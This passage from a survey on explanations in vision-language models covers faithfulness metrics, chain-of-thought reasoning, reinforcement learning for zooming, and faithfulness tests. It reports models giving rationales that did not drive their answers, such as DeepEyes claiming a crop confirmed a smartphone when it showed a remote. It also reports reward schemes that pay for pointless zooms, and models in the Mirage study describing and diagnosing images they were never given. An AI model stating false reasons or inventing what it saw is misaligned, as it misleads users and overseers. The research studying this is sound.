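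The test uses Grad-CAM, the gradient method for importance maps, twice. One run measures how much each object in the picture contributed to the answer's score, and the other how much it contributes to the probability of the human sentence. The faithfulness score is the cosine between the two lists of contributions, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common:

$$S_f = \cos\big(g(\text{answer}),\ g(\text{explanation})\big)$$

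Suppose the surfer, the board and the wave in a surfing picture contribute (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) to the answer "surfing". A sentence about the man on his board with contributions (0.7, 0.6, 0.1) scores 0.99, while a sentence about the waves with contributions (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) scores 0.25. The final threshold was 0.3, so the explainer would train only on the first sentence. An extra penalty, $1 - S_f$, then pulls the two sets of contributions closer together.

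About 30% of the human explanations couldn't be traced to the objects behind the model's answer. Wu and Mooney suggest that people may have cited evidence different from the model's, or that the explainer may have failed to connect the words with the right objects.

With about 15,000 randomly chosen training explanations, the average faithfulness score was 0.38. It rose to 0.45 with filtered explanations and 0.56 with the extra penalty. The second increase is partly circular, since the penalty trains the model on the score itself. A check with LIME is more independent. LIME hides random sets of objects, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each object a weight. The similarity between the two most influential objects and those mentioned in the explanation rose from 0.60 to 0.71.

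This is progress towards a report, but only at the level of regions. A sentence can name the right object and be wrong about what the model took from it. The model might have answered "surfing" because of the man's wetsuit, while the sentence says that he is riding a wave. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that the score covers only the image. If the model based its answer mostly on the words "What sport", a sentence about the surfer could still score well.

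### Choosing a reason from a list

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a benchmark of 290,000 questions about 110,000 film scenes. A model picks one of four answers and then one of four reasons, which avoids the problem of grading free text. In one scene, a person points a gun at someone. The right answer is that two people are robbing a bank, and the right reason mentions what looks like a bank vault in the background.

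The wrong options are right answers (or reasons) from other questions. Each one serves three times as a wrong option, so it is right 25% of the time and a model can't spot it by its style. To choose wrong options, a program gives every pairing of a question *i* with a response *j* a weight:

$$W_{ij} = \log P_{\text{rel}}(q_i, r_j) + \lambda \log\big(1 - P_{\text{sim}}(r_i, r_j)\big)$$

The first term rewards relevance to the question, and the second penalises similarity in meaning to the right response. With λ = 1, a response with relevance 0.8 and similarity 0.9 scores −2.53, and one with relevance 0.5 and similarity 0.1 scores −0.80. The program favours the response scoring −0.80 because the other is probably also a right answer.

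The benchmark's own model, R2C, chose the right answer 65.1% of the time and the right reason 67.3%. It got both right 44.0% of the time, compared with 85.0% for people. But BERT, a language model given only the text, picked the right reason 64.5% of the time. Choosing a reason was therefore largely a matter of matching its wording to the answer.

The models in this comparison also don't explain their own answers. Separate models choose the answer and the reason, and the second always receives the correct answer, whatever the first chose. If R2C's success at one step were unrelated to its success at the other, it would get both right 65.1% × 67.3% = 43.8% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. *Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) criticises this arrangement and instead gives the second stage the model's own predicted answer. Its results were competitive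 with the best model of the time.

A high score on the second stage shows that a model can recognise a good justification. It is not evidence of how the answer was reached, because the model that picked the reason did not pick the answer.

### Producing both at once

Other designs compute the answer and the explanation together. Li and colleagues trained theirs on VQA-E, a dataset of explanations generated from existing captions. Each photograph in the VQA data had five captions. For every question, a program picked the caption whose words were closest to the question and answer, turned the question and answer into a statement, and merged the statement with the caption. It kept only results above a similarity threshold, leaving 269,786 explanations that covered 41% of the questions. The method produced explanations for 90% of "What sport is" questions but only 4% of "Do you" questions, which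 often ask for an opinion that no caption contains.

Human judges rated the merged sentences 4.23 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 2.72 for the caption alone. But the people who wrote the captions had never seen the questions, so these explanations are descriptions adapted to fit an answer.

The model fuses the image and the question into one vector and passes it to two branches. One scores 3,129 possible answers and the other writes the sentence. Training minimizes the sum of the two branches' losses, so it shapes the fused vector for both tasks. Neither branch receives the other's output when the model answers a question. A good sentence therefore shows that the fused vector contained the information the sentence expresses, but the answering branch may not have used that information.

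Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, went further and dropped the separate answering model. An image encoder feeds a small version of the language model GPT-2, which writes one string containing the answer, "because" and the explanation. Training penalises every word in the same way:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The researchers describe the explanation as intrinsic and connected to the reasoning that produced the answer. They didn't test this, and the order of the words counts against it. The probability of the whole string splits into

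$$p(\text{answer}, \text{explanation} \mid I, Q) = p(\text{answer} \mid I, Q)\; \times\; p(\text{explanation} \mid I, Q, \text{answer})$$

The first factor doesn't contain the explanation, so the answer is the same whether or not the model goes on to generate one. NLX-GPT merges the two stages of PJ-X into one network, but it still answers first and explains afterwards.

Sharing a network gives the explanation access to the same internal vectors as the answer, which a separate explainer may lack, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation and the answer agree. Asked "Is it raining?", NLX-GPT answered "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". Asked whether it was daytime, it answered yes because a man was standing in front of a kitchen stove. The researchers suspected that training gave the answer too little weight compared with the other words, but increasing that weight didn't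 help.

### How researchers scored the sentences

The usual scores measure overlap with sentences that people wrote. BLEU, for instance, counts how many of a generated sentence's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a human one. Suppose a person justified the answer "yes" to "Is the water calm?" with "there are no waves". All three words of "there are waves" match, although it contradicts the answer, while a good explanation such as "the surface is flat" has no matching words.

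An explainer can also achieve high overlap without seeing the picture. In the comparison by Sammani and colleagues, an explainer that received only the question and answer got a four-word BLEU score of 17.3 on VQA-X. RVT, a similar explainer that also received image features, got 17.4.

Human ratings avoid these faults. The benchmark *e-ViL* (2021) set up a common procedure in which three people judge whether the explanation justifies the answer, for each of 300 questions that the model answered correctly. "Yes" counts as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0, so two "yes" ratings and a "weak no" average 0.78. An overall score multiplies this rating by the model's accuracy on the task. The comparison showed a significant gap between generated and human explanations. The benchmark's own model, e-UG, which answers first and then explains with GPT-2, was significantly better than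 the others at describing what was in the image.

Sammani and colleagues followed the same procedure for NLX-GPT and compared its scores with the published ones. In e-SNLI-VE, the other dataset in the table, a model decides whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

| System | Rating, VQA-X | Accuracy, VQA-X | Rating, e-SNLI-VE | Accuracy, e-SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
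| PJ-X | 65.4 | 76.4% | 59.6 | 69.2% |
| Wu and Mooney | 63.2 | 75.5% | 58.5 | 73.7% |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 80.5% | 68.9 | 79.5% |
| NLX-GPT | 83.2 | 83.1% | 67.4 | 73.9% |

Different people rated NLX-GPT, so small differences between it and the other systems mean little. The system built to be faithful has the lowest rating on both datasets. It trails PJ-X by only one or two points, but it got no credit in the ratings for tying its words to the evidence for the answer.

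Human ratings and BLEU scores measure whether a written justification is plausible. They can't show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, because neither examines the model's computation. A rater sees only a picture, a question, an answer and a sentence, so two models that produce the same answer and sentence must get the same rating, even if one used the picture and the other guessed from the question. Leaving wrongly answered questions out of the evaluation also hides the cases where a user would most need a warning.

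Sammani and colleagues proposed another measure, in which a language model predicts the hidden answer from the question and explanation. For instance, "it has a long neck and black spots" should lead to "giraffe". The language model predicted the answer correctly from 77.82% of NLX-GPT's VQA-X explanations and 86.35% of the human ones. This measure detects explanations that don't fit the answer, but it too would give the same result if the model being explained had guessed its answer.

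### Did explaining make the answers better?

Li and colleagues have the best evidence that learning to write explanations improved a model's answers. On the paired VQA data, their model scored 61.78% when it trained only on answers and 63.51% when it also learned to write explanations. When they replaced the explanations with random captions of the same photographs, accuracy fell to 58.74%. The content of the explanations therefore mattered, unlike the content of the human attention maps in HINT, which random numbers could replace.

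They argue that a model can often guess an answer from the question, but has to look at the picture to explain it. In one example, the model trained on explanations attended to a person's hand and answered "feeding giraffe", while the model trained without them attended to the giraffe and answered "standing". The gain was also larger for models with attention (1.3 to 1.7 points) than for one without it (0.7). But part of the gain may have a less interesting cause. The program that made the explanations merged the answer into them, so learning to write them partly trained the model on the answer again. Training on the most relevant caption, without the merging, gave only 62.18%.

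NLX-GPT was 2.6 points more accurate than e-UG on VQA-X but 5.6 points less accurate on e-SNLI-VE. The models differ in their image encoders and training as well as in how they produce explanations, so neither result isolates the effect of explaining. On VQA-X, the researchers also counted an answer as correct if any annotator had given it, which is more generous than the official score. Wu and Mooney froze their answering model before training the explainer, so training the explainer couldn't affect the answers' accuracy.

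Even a clear gain in accuracy wouldn't show that the explanations correctly describe how the model reached its answers. Learning to write about a picture may improve the features a model extracts from it, and therefore its answers, even if the explanation leaves out what decided a particular answer.

### From "convincing" to "understood"

Much of the enthusiasm for written explanations rests on an argument like this:

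1. People find the model's explanations convincing.
2. People find an explanation convincing only if it matches how the model works.
3. Someone who has an explanation that matches how the model works understands the model, at least in that case.

Good ratings for an explanation don't show that people understand the model. People judge an explanation by comparing it with the picture and with what they know about the world, and an explanation can match both however the model reached its answer.

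Sieker and colleagues tested this by introducing a controlled fault. They gave grey pictures to PJ-X, NLX-GPT and a relative of NLX-GPT, all trained on color pictures. The 160 participants saw the pictures in color and didn't know about the change. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations. Participants rated the system from 1 to 5 on its ability to recognize colors, shapes, materials and scenes, and on its overall competence. The researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly in color and incorrectly in grey.

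People who saw explanations rated the colorblind models' color ability higher than people who did not. On photographs, the average rating was 2.25 with explanations and 1.71 without for PJ-X, and 2.36 and 1.73 for NLX-GPT. Ratings for everything else were higher too. If the explanations had helped people understand the models, those who saw them should have spotted the trouble with color.

Some of that may have been justified, since a model that can't see color may still recognise shapes, and an explanation can show this. But this doesn't justify the ratings for color. The participants weren't completely fooled, as their ratings stayed low and they scored color slightly below the other abilities, with or without explanations. Each participant also saw a mixture of systems, with and without the fault, which made it hard to learn how any one system behaved.

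The explanations themselves show what went wrong. Asked what season a photograph showed, NLX-GPT answered "summer" when the photograph was in color, because the grass was green and the trees cast shadows. When it was in grey, the model answered "fall because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although its input contained no green. The researchers think the models guessed colors from the question or the context, as trees are usually green. They also tried an automatic measure, BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the words in an explanation with human explanations, but it hardly detected the fault either. NLX-GPT's score on photographs was 0.72 in both color and grey.

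Limiting the second premise to models that write the answer and the explanation together does not seem to save it. A separate explainer has an obvious opportunity to make things up, but NLX-GPT writes both together, and explanations raised its color rating slightly more than they raised PJ-X's.

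## Reasoning written before the answer

NLX-GPT wrote its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not affect the answer. If a model instead writes its reasoning *R* first and its answer *A* afterwards, the probability of the whole text splits into

$$p(R, A \mid I, Q) = p(R \mid I, Q)\times p(A \mid I, Q, R)$$

where *I* is the image and *Q* the question. The answer can now depend on the reasoning, because the model generates it with the reasoning already part of its input. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. The idea comes from work on language models, which often solve arithmetic and logic problems better when they write out intermediate steps.

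### ScienceQA put the explanation second

Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to questions with pictures in *Learn to Explain*. They objected, as others had before, that black-box models "only generate the final decision without reliably revealing the underlying reasoning ...". Their dataset, ScienceQA, has 21,208 multiple-choice questions from school science lessons, and 48.7% of them come with a picture. Most questions also have a lecture on the general background and an explanation of the particular answer. One question shows a baby opening a cabinet door. The lecture is about pushes and pulls, the explanation is that the force on the door is toward the baby's hand, and the answer is that the force is a pull.

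The researchers tested two language models, GPT-3 and the much smaller UnifiedQA. Neither could take in images, so a captioning program turned each picture into text. GPT-3 received two solved questions before each new one. It scored 73.97% when the solved questions contained only answers and 75.17% when they also contained lectures and explanations, a gain of 1.20 points, or about 51 of the 4,241 test questions. UnifiedQA, which the researchers trained further on ScienceQA, gained 3.99 points, from 70.12% to 74.11%. With explanations, it needed only 40% of the training data to match its score from training on all the data without them.

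In both setups, however, the explanation came after the answer. The solved questions given to GPT-3 had the form "The answer is C. BECAUSE: ...", and GPT-3 replied in the same form. So its explanation of a question can't have helped it answer that question. GPT-3's gain must have come from the explanations in the solved questions, and UnifiedQA's from how explanations changed its weights during training. *DDCoT* (2023) treats GPT-3's result as no real improvement, since GPT-3 had scored 74.04% with no solved questions.

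Lu and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with the reasoning before the answer, on 1,000 test questions. It scored 73.6% with the answer first, 56.0% with the explanation first, and 51.5% when it wrote the explanation and the lecture before answering. They attributed the drop mainly to length, because GPT-3 was more likely to stop early or reach the length limit before it gave an answer.

Another test measured how much a good explanation could help GPT-3. The model scored 94.03% when it received the human explanation along with the question, but only 73.59% when it received the lecture instead. Some of that difference may be trivial, since an explanation can contain the answer. For example, an explanation about two magnets ends "So, these magnets will attract each other."

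### Two stages, and reasons the model invented

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, found the same drop in a small model trained on ScienceQA and looked for the cause. Length couldn't explain it this time, because the outputs always stayed under 400 tokens and the limit was 512. So they split the work between two networks with the same design. One writes a rationale from the question, and the other uses the question and the rationale to give the answer.

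| What the model does | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | text | 81.63% |
| Writes a rationale, then the answer, in one go | text | 69.32% |
| Writes the answer, then a rationale, in one go | text | 69.68% |
| Uses separate networks for rationale and answer | text | 78.57% |
| Uses separate networks | text and caption | 79.37% |
| Answers directly | text and image features | 82.62% |
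| Uses separate networks | text and image features | 85.31% |

Splitting the work recovered most of the loss, but the text-only version still did worse than answering directly. The researchers read 50 of its wrong answers and found invented details in 56% of the rationales. In one question, a picture shows two magnets with a north pole facing a south pole. The network, which had no picture, generated a rationale almost word for word the same as the human one, except that it had two south poles facing each other and so concluded that the magnets would repel. Across the test set, the rationales still scored 90.73 out of 100 for overlap with human ones, because swapping "north" for "south" hardly affects such a score even though it reverses the answer.

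A caption added only 0.80 points, since a short description seldom mentions which pole faces which. What helped was giving both networks vectors for the patches of the image. In each network, every word's vector collects information from the patches, and a gate then mixes the two:

$$H = (1-\lambda)\,H_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,H_{\text{image}}$$

The network uses the text and image vectors to compute λ, the weight given to the image, which lies between 0 and 1. If a position holds 0.2 for the text and 1.0 for the image, and λ is 0.25, the mixed value is 0.4. With image features, accuracy reached 85.31%, and 60.7% of the errors with invented rationales disappeared.

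The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of reasoning first. With the same image features, writing a rationale before answering added 2.69 points. In a larger version of the model, the gain was 5.89 points, from 84.56% to 90.45%. These gains are specific to a dataset with thousands of human rationales to learn from. The answer network trained on those human rationales and received generated ones only in testing, so it probably relied too heavily on bad ones.

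In a later check of 50 errors by the finished system, 6% had a correct or empty rationale. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rationale may not have influenced the answer in those cases.

### Looking at the picture again

If a model processes an image only once, the reasoning it writes can't recover a detail it missed. Most vision-language models shrink a photograph to a fixed size, so small print on a receipt may be unreadable before any reasoning starts. A model can avoid this by choosing a region to crop from the original and processing the enlarged crop.

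Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Visual CoT*, built a dataset to teach this. It has about 438,000 questions and answers, each with a box around the region needed to answer, and about 98,000 also have written reasoning steps. Their model works as follows:

1. It receives the whole picture and the question, with a request for the coordinates of the region that would help most.
2. It writes four numbers that define a box.
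3. A program crops that region, widening it if it is very small.
4. The same vision encoder and projection turn the crop into vectors.
5. The model answers from the vectors of the whole picture and those of the crop together.

Because the box comes before the answer, the researchers could replace it and measure the effect on the answers, which ChatGPT graded from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.443 without any crop, 0.453 with a randomly placed box, 0.490 with a box in the centre, 0.550 with the model's own box and 0.752 with the correct box from the dataset's annotations. So the answers depended on what the crop contained, and a random crop was hardly better than none. The gain was largest on scanned receipts, where the grade rose from 0.044 to 0.341.

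The pattern did not hold for questions about birds, where answers got a better grade with a random box (0.683) than with the model's own box (0.556) or the correct one (0.577). The averages are also weak evidence about any single answer, which may have needed only the view of the whole picture.

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that could crop, zoom and rotate a picture while reasoning, as often as they needed. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reports 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details. V* has 191 crowded pictures averaging 2,246 × 1,582 pixels, according to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026). OpenAI also listed problems, including redundant zooms, misread crops, and reasoning that varied between attempts. It has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT.

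### Rewards that check only the answer

Visual CoT learned from boxes that its dataset supplied. Many newer systems learn when and where to zoom through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times. A program checks only the final answer and gives attempt *i* a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which measures how it did compared with the others:

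$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of four attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes every token of a right attempt more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Rewarding only the final answer means that nobody has to write example reasoning, which was the costly part of ScienceQA. It also means that the reasoning doesn't have to meet any standard. If one correct attempt reads a sign in the picture and another guesses from the usual wording of such signs, both get +1, and so does every sentence in them.

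Cho and colleagues make this argument about questions with several pictures, where an attempt that reads the answer off one picture gets the same reward as one that combines them. Other groups had trained 22 public models further from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mostly with reinforcement learning. Consistent with the argument, these models gained at most 1.6 points on ASTERISM, a benchmark of questions that need more than one picture.

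Their remedy, cross-image credit assignment, keeps the reward but divides it unevenly among the tokens. For each token $y_t$ that the model wrote, it compares the token's probability given all the pictures with its probability given the single most helpful picture:

$$\sigma_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{all pictures}) - \max_k \log p(y_t \mid \text{picture } k \text{ only})$$

Suppose a model compares two photographs of a room and writes "the lamp is now on the left". The word "lamp" may have a probability of 0.9 with both photographs and 0.9 with the second alone, so its σ is 0. The word "now" may have 0.6 with both, but 0.3 with the first alone and 0.2 with the second alone. Its σ is log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. Each token's share of the advantage is then multiplied by a weight

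$$w_t = 1 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(h_t - \bar h), \qquad h_t = \tanh\frac{\sigma_t - \bar\sigma}{\tau}$$

where the bars stand for averages, β sets how strong the effect is and τ sets its scale. If these two words were the only ones, with β = 0.5 and τ = 0.35, "now" would get a weight of about 1.19 and "lamp" about 0.81. In a wrong attempt the same weights apply to the penalty, so the words that relate the pictures also take more of the blame.

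After training on the same data, the three models scored as follows on ASTERISM:

| Model | Before | GRPO | Best of the other four methods | Cross-image credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.7 | 41.7 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 58.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 70.6 |

The gains over the starting models are 6.0, 2.6 and 4.9 points. Cho and colleagues also ran the control that undermined the claims for HINT, which trained models on human attention maps. When they shuffled the σ values among the tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.3, slightly below plain GRPO, so the improvement came from the measured link to the pictures, not from uneven weighting alone. The advantage over GRPO was also larger when all the pictures were visible than when only one was.

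The method raises the reward for words whose probability depends on more than one picture, but it doesn't check whether those words are true. A false comparison can still earn extra reward when the attempt ends in the right answer.

### Zooming without needing to

The same weakness affects models that learn to zoom. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, which zoom on more than 94% of questions. On V* and another test with very large pictures, zooming improved their accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it. When the researchers repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The model was learning to answer from the whole picture, and it kept zooming because attempts with a pointless zoom earned the full reward.

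Their remedy is to choose questions for which the zoom matters. For each candidate question, the current model answers several times from the whole picture alone, and several times with the correct crop added. The question enters training only if the crop raises accuracy by at least a set amount δ:

$$\text{acc}(\text{picture} + \text{crop}) - \text{acc}(\text{picture}) \ge \delta$$

A question that the model gets right in 7 of 8 attempts with or without the crop is useless for this purpose, while one where the crop raises its score from 2 of 8 to 7 of 8 is ideal. The researchers repeat the check as the model improves, and add a small reward for answering without a zoom when the model can do so reliably. Their model, built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 90.1% on V*, compared with 78.5% for the original. On the test with very large pictures, it scored 77.3% with zooming and 71.5% without, so zooming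 now added 5.8 points.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, edited the image instead. For example, they made three versions of a 45-megapixel street photograph in which a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote, and asked the same question about each. A model that assumes people hold up smartphones is right once and wrong twice. They call such a group a contrast set and count it as solved only if all three answers are right. This is similar to the paired pictures in VQA v2 but stricter.

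Their training method compares each attempt only with other attempts on the same version, and gives it more credit if the model also does well on the other versions:

$$A_{v,i} = (1 + \lambda\, w_v)\,(c_{v,i} - \bar c_{v,-i})$$

Here $c_{v,i}$ is 1 if attempt *i* on version *v* is right and 0 if not, and $\bar c_{v,-i}$ is the average of the other attempts on that version. The weight $w_v$ is the product of the model's accuracies on the other versions, and λ is 0.5. A model that always answers "smartphone" gets every attempt on the first version right and every attempt on the others wrong. Attempts on the same version all get the same result, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce the guess.

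Suppose the model always recognises the smartphone, recognises the calculator half the time, and gets the remote right in one of four attempts. For the correct attempt, the average of the other three is 0 and the weight is 1 × 0.5, so the advantage is 1.25.

The benchmark has 762 contrast sets, and the edited object covers a median of 0.0075% of the photograph. Every system in the table below could zoom. The middle column shows results with every view limited to one megapixel, and the last column shows results with the largest input each model accepts.

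| System | Sets solved, 1 megapixel | Sets solved, largest input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 26.2% | 34.6% |
| The same, trained with GRPO on each version | 50.2% | 59.3% |
| ViRA-9B | 46.9% | 63.3% |
| ViRA-27B | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum thinking | 59.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna, maximum thinking | 47.4% | 26.6% |

ViRA-27B is the strongest of the zooming systems here, and it also scored 97.6% on V*. The comparison with commercial models is limited because Lin and colleagues tested only two.

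Most of the improvement seems to come from the training questions rather than the new formula. Ordinary GRPO on the same data took Qwen3.5-9B from 34.6% to 59.3% at the largest size, and the formula added four more points. GRPO did better at one megapixel, and at four of five sizes on 78 more sets of unedited photos taken by the researchers, but ViRA-9B did better on all eight general benchmarks. GRPO's strength makes sense because asking about the remote and the calculator already makes the guess a losing strategy.

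### What drove the change

The papers partly support the idea that systems began to reason in writing because researchers had complained about black boxes. ScienceQA opens with this complaint, and Shao and colleagues write that the black-box design of vision-language models makes them harder to interpret. *VG-CoT* (2026), a dataset that ties each reasoning step to coordinates in the picture, lists trustworthy reasoning among its goals. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe chain of thought as a standard way of making these models interpretable, although they consider its faithfulness unclear.

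Other researchers give accuracy as the reason. Zhang and colleagues start from the success of written reasoning in language models and ask how to extend it to pictures. OpenAI presents zooming as a way to analyse images more accurately and solve harder problems, though its announcement also mentions step-by-step explanations for a user who uploads a photograph of an economics problem set. Kuang and colleagues' survey lists chain-of-thought prompting among the methods that improve answer accuracy. Even researchers who criticise black boxes usually want better scores. ScienceQA's researchers hoped that explanations would help models learn from less data, and Shao and colleagues criticise models as much for missing small details as for being opaque.

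Introductions are weak evidence of motive, since researchers list every benefit that might interest a reader. The choices they made when accuracy and explanation conflicted are better evidence. GPT-3 scored more than ten points lower on ScienceQA when it explained before answering, so the researchers put the answer first, though the explanation could then no longer show how the model got there. Zhang and colleagues chose their two-stage version over the one-stage version because it scored higher.

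The methods for reasoning before answering came from language models, where step-by-step prompts first appeared and rewards for checkable answers had already improved results in mathematics and code. The VQA researchers who wanted explanations between 2016 and 2018 had mostly built systems that answered first and explained afterwards. Their demand for explanations probably influenced which datasets people built and how they described their work, but higher scores and the example of language models account for most of the shift to reasoning first.

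### "The answer comes after the reasoning, so the reasoning explains it"

Whatever the motive, a user now sees several sentences of reasoning and then an answer, and it is natural to take the sentences as the explanation. The argument goes:

1. The model writes its reasoning before its answer.
2. It generates each word from everything that came before, including the reasoning.
3. So the reasoning explains the answer.

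The first two statements are true of these systems, but the conclusion also requires that the answer depend on the content of the reasoning. It may not, because the answer's probability in the formula at the start of this section, $p(A \mid I, Q, R)$, is still conditioned on the picture and the question. Suppose a model describes a racket and then answers "tennis" with a probability of 0.95. If the probability would also have been 0.95 after a remark about the weather, or after no reasoning at all, the sentence about the racket didn't produce the answer. In a program like ViperGPT's, by contrast, the last step receives only the numbers that the earlier steps computed.

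Even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, that reasoning may not fully explain it. A model may lean towards "tennis" because the question began with "What sport is", write about a racket because rackets go with tennis, and then answer from its own sentence. Deleting the sentence might change the answer, but the reasoning never mentions the question's opening words, which started the process. To explain the answer, the steps must also report what led the model to write them.

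A false rationale can still meet the condition of dependence. If the answer network in the magnet example chose "repel" because the rationale described two south poles facing each other, the rationale gives the real reason for the answer even though it is wrong about the magnets. A true rationale can also fail the condition, as the correct rationales followed by wrong answers suggest.

A reward based only on the final answer does not help secure either condition, because it is the same whether or not the written reasoning contributed to the answer. When DeepEyes was shown the version of the street photograph with the TV remote, it zoomed in on the whole remote, wrote that the crop confirmed a smartphone, and answered "smartphone". When Lin and colleagues showed it only that crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote".

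## Faithfulness: whether the stated reason produced the answer

DeepEyes generated a false statement that its crop of a TV remote confirmed a smartphone. The photograph alone can't show whether that statement was also unfaithful. If the model had misread the crop, the statement correctly described what led to the answer. If the model answered "smartphone" because people in street photographs usually hold one, the statement described a confirmation that never happened. The second explanation is more likely, since the model identified the remote when it was given only the crop.

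### A faithful reason can be a bad one

A fully faithful explanation must report something that helped produce the answer and omit nothing that decided it. People often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, with the correctness of the answer, and with grounding, which means that the explanation's statements about the picture are true.

A faithful explanation need not be plausible or accompany a correct answer, as Waterbirds illustrates. In this test set, a model sorts birds into water birds and land birds, and many of the pictures show a bird against the wrong background. Suppose a model uses only the background. Shown a gull over a lake, it answers "water bird" and writes that the bird has webbed feet. The answer is correct, and the explanation is grounded and plausible, but it is unfaithful because the feet did not affect the answer. Shown the same gull in front of a forest, the model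 answers "land bird" and writes that there are trees behind it. The answer is wrong, and the explanation would not convince anyone who knows gulls, but it is faithful. It is also far more useful to a developer because it reveals that the model relies on the background.

Researchers don't always use "faithfulness" this way. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues) uses "visual faithfulness" for whether the steps that describe the picture are true of it, which is grounding. It shows models that misdescribe a picture but answer correctly, and one that describes the picture correctly but answers wrongly. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) requires the reasoning both to influence the answer and to contain enough information to reach the correct one. By the second condition, the sentence about the trees would be unfaithful, although it is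 an exact report.

### What three kinds of test can show

Nobody can compare a sentence with the whole computation behind an answer, so researchers change something and look at what follows.

One method is to plant a misleading cue, such as "I reckon the answer is B", in the question or the picture. If a model that had answered correctly switches to B, the cue caused the switch, and a faithful explanation has to mention it. Answers vary from run to run, so careful studies ask each question several times. If a model picks B in 1 of 10 runs without the cue and in 7 of 10 with it, the cue raises the rate of B answers by 60 percentage points, and about one in seven of the B answers given with the cue would probably have occurred anyway. The test is good at detecting explanations that omit the planted cue, but it doesn't detect other omissions.

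Another method is to remove or alter the picture. A model that describes a picture it was never given can't be reporting what it saw. This shows that a model can produce such text without a picture, but not that a picture has no effect when there is one. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) describes a more targeted test, in which a program identifies the things an explanation cites, removes or changes them in the picture, and checks whether the answer and explanation change accordingly. If a model answers "firefighting" because it sees a hydrant, removing the hydrant should make the answer more likely to change. On 120 questions that need outside knowledge, several models had substantial faithfulness gaps. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal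 Perturbations*, built a similar framework for chest X-rays because existing evaluations mostly check answers and formatting.

The remaining method is to edit the reasoning or cut it short. If the answer stays the same when a step is removed, it didn't need that step, and if it changes, the text had some influence in the edited run. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, avoid this test for two reasons. Edited reasoning is unlike what the model would have written, so the model's behavior in the test may not carry over to ordinary runs. The test also assumes that the answer depends only on the written reasoning, but a hidden factor may have produced both.

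### Taking the picture away

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the image-removal test on the leading models of the time. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any picture. A typical question was "What is the license plate number shown?" GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing picture or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage.

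Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as if it could see a missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a plate number as BYR 3342, from Texas, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Without a tissue image, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, each with textbook details. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models recognized that the image was missing more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question made them answer as if it were there again.

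Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each, without providing any images. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered "normal" replies and refusals combined. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model may still diagnose a serious disease.

These rates limit how strongly a confident description indicates that a model had a picture. Suppose a model always gives a confident description when it has a picture. If it also gives one 60% of the time without a picture, a confident description favours the hypothesis that it had a picture by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7 to 1. At 90%, the ratio is about 1.1 to 1, and the description is almost no evidence.

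### Benchmark scores without pictures

Blind baselines had been part of VQA since 2015, but Asadi and colleagues ran theirs differently. They sent benchmark questions with the usual instructions and simply left out the pictures, without telling the model. For each model and benchmark they computed

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}}$$

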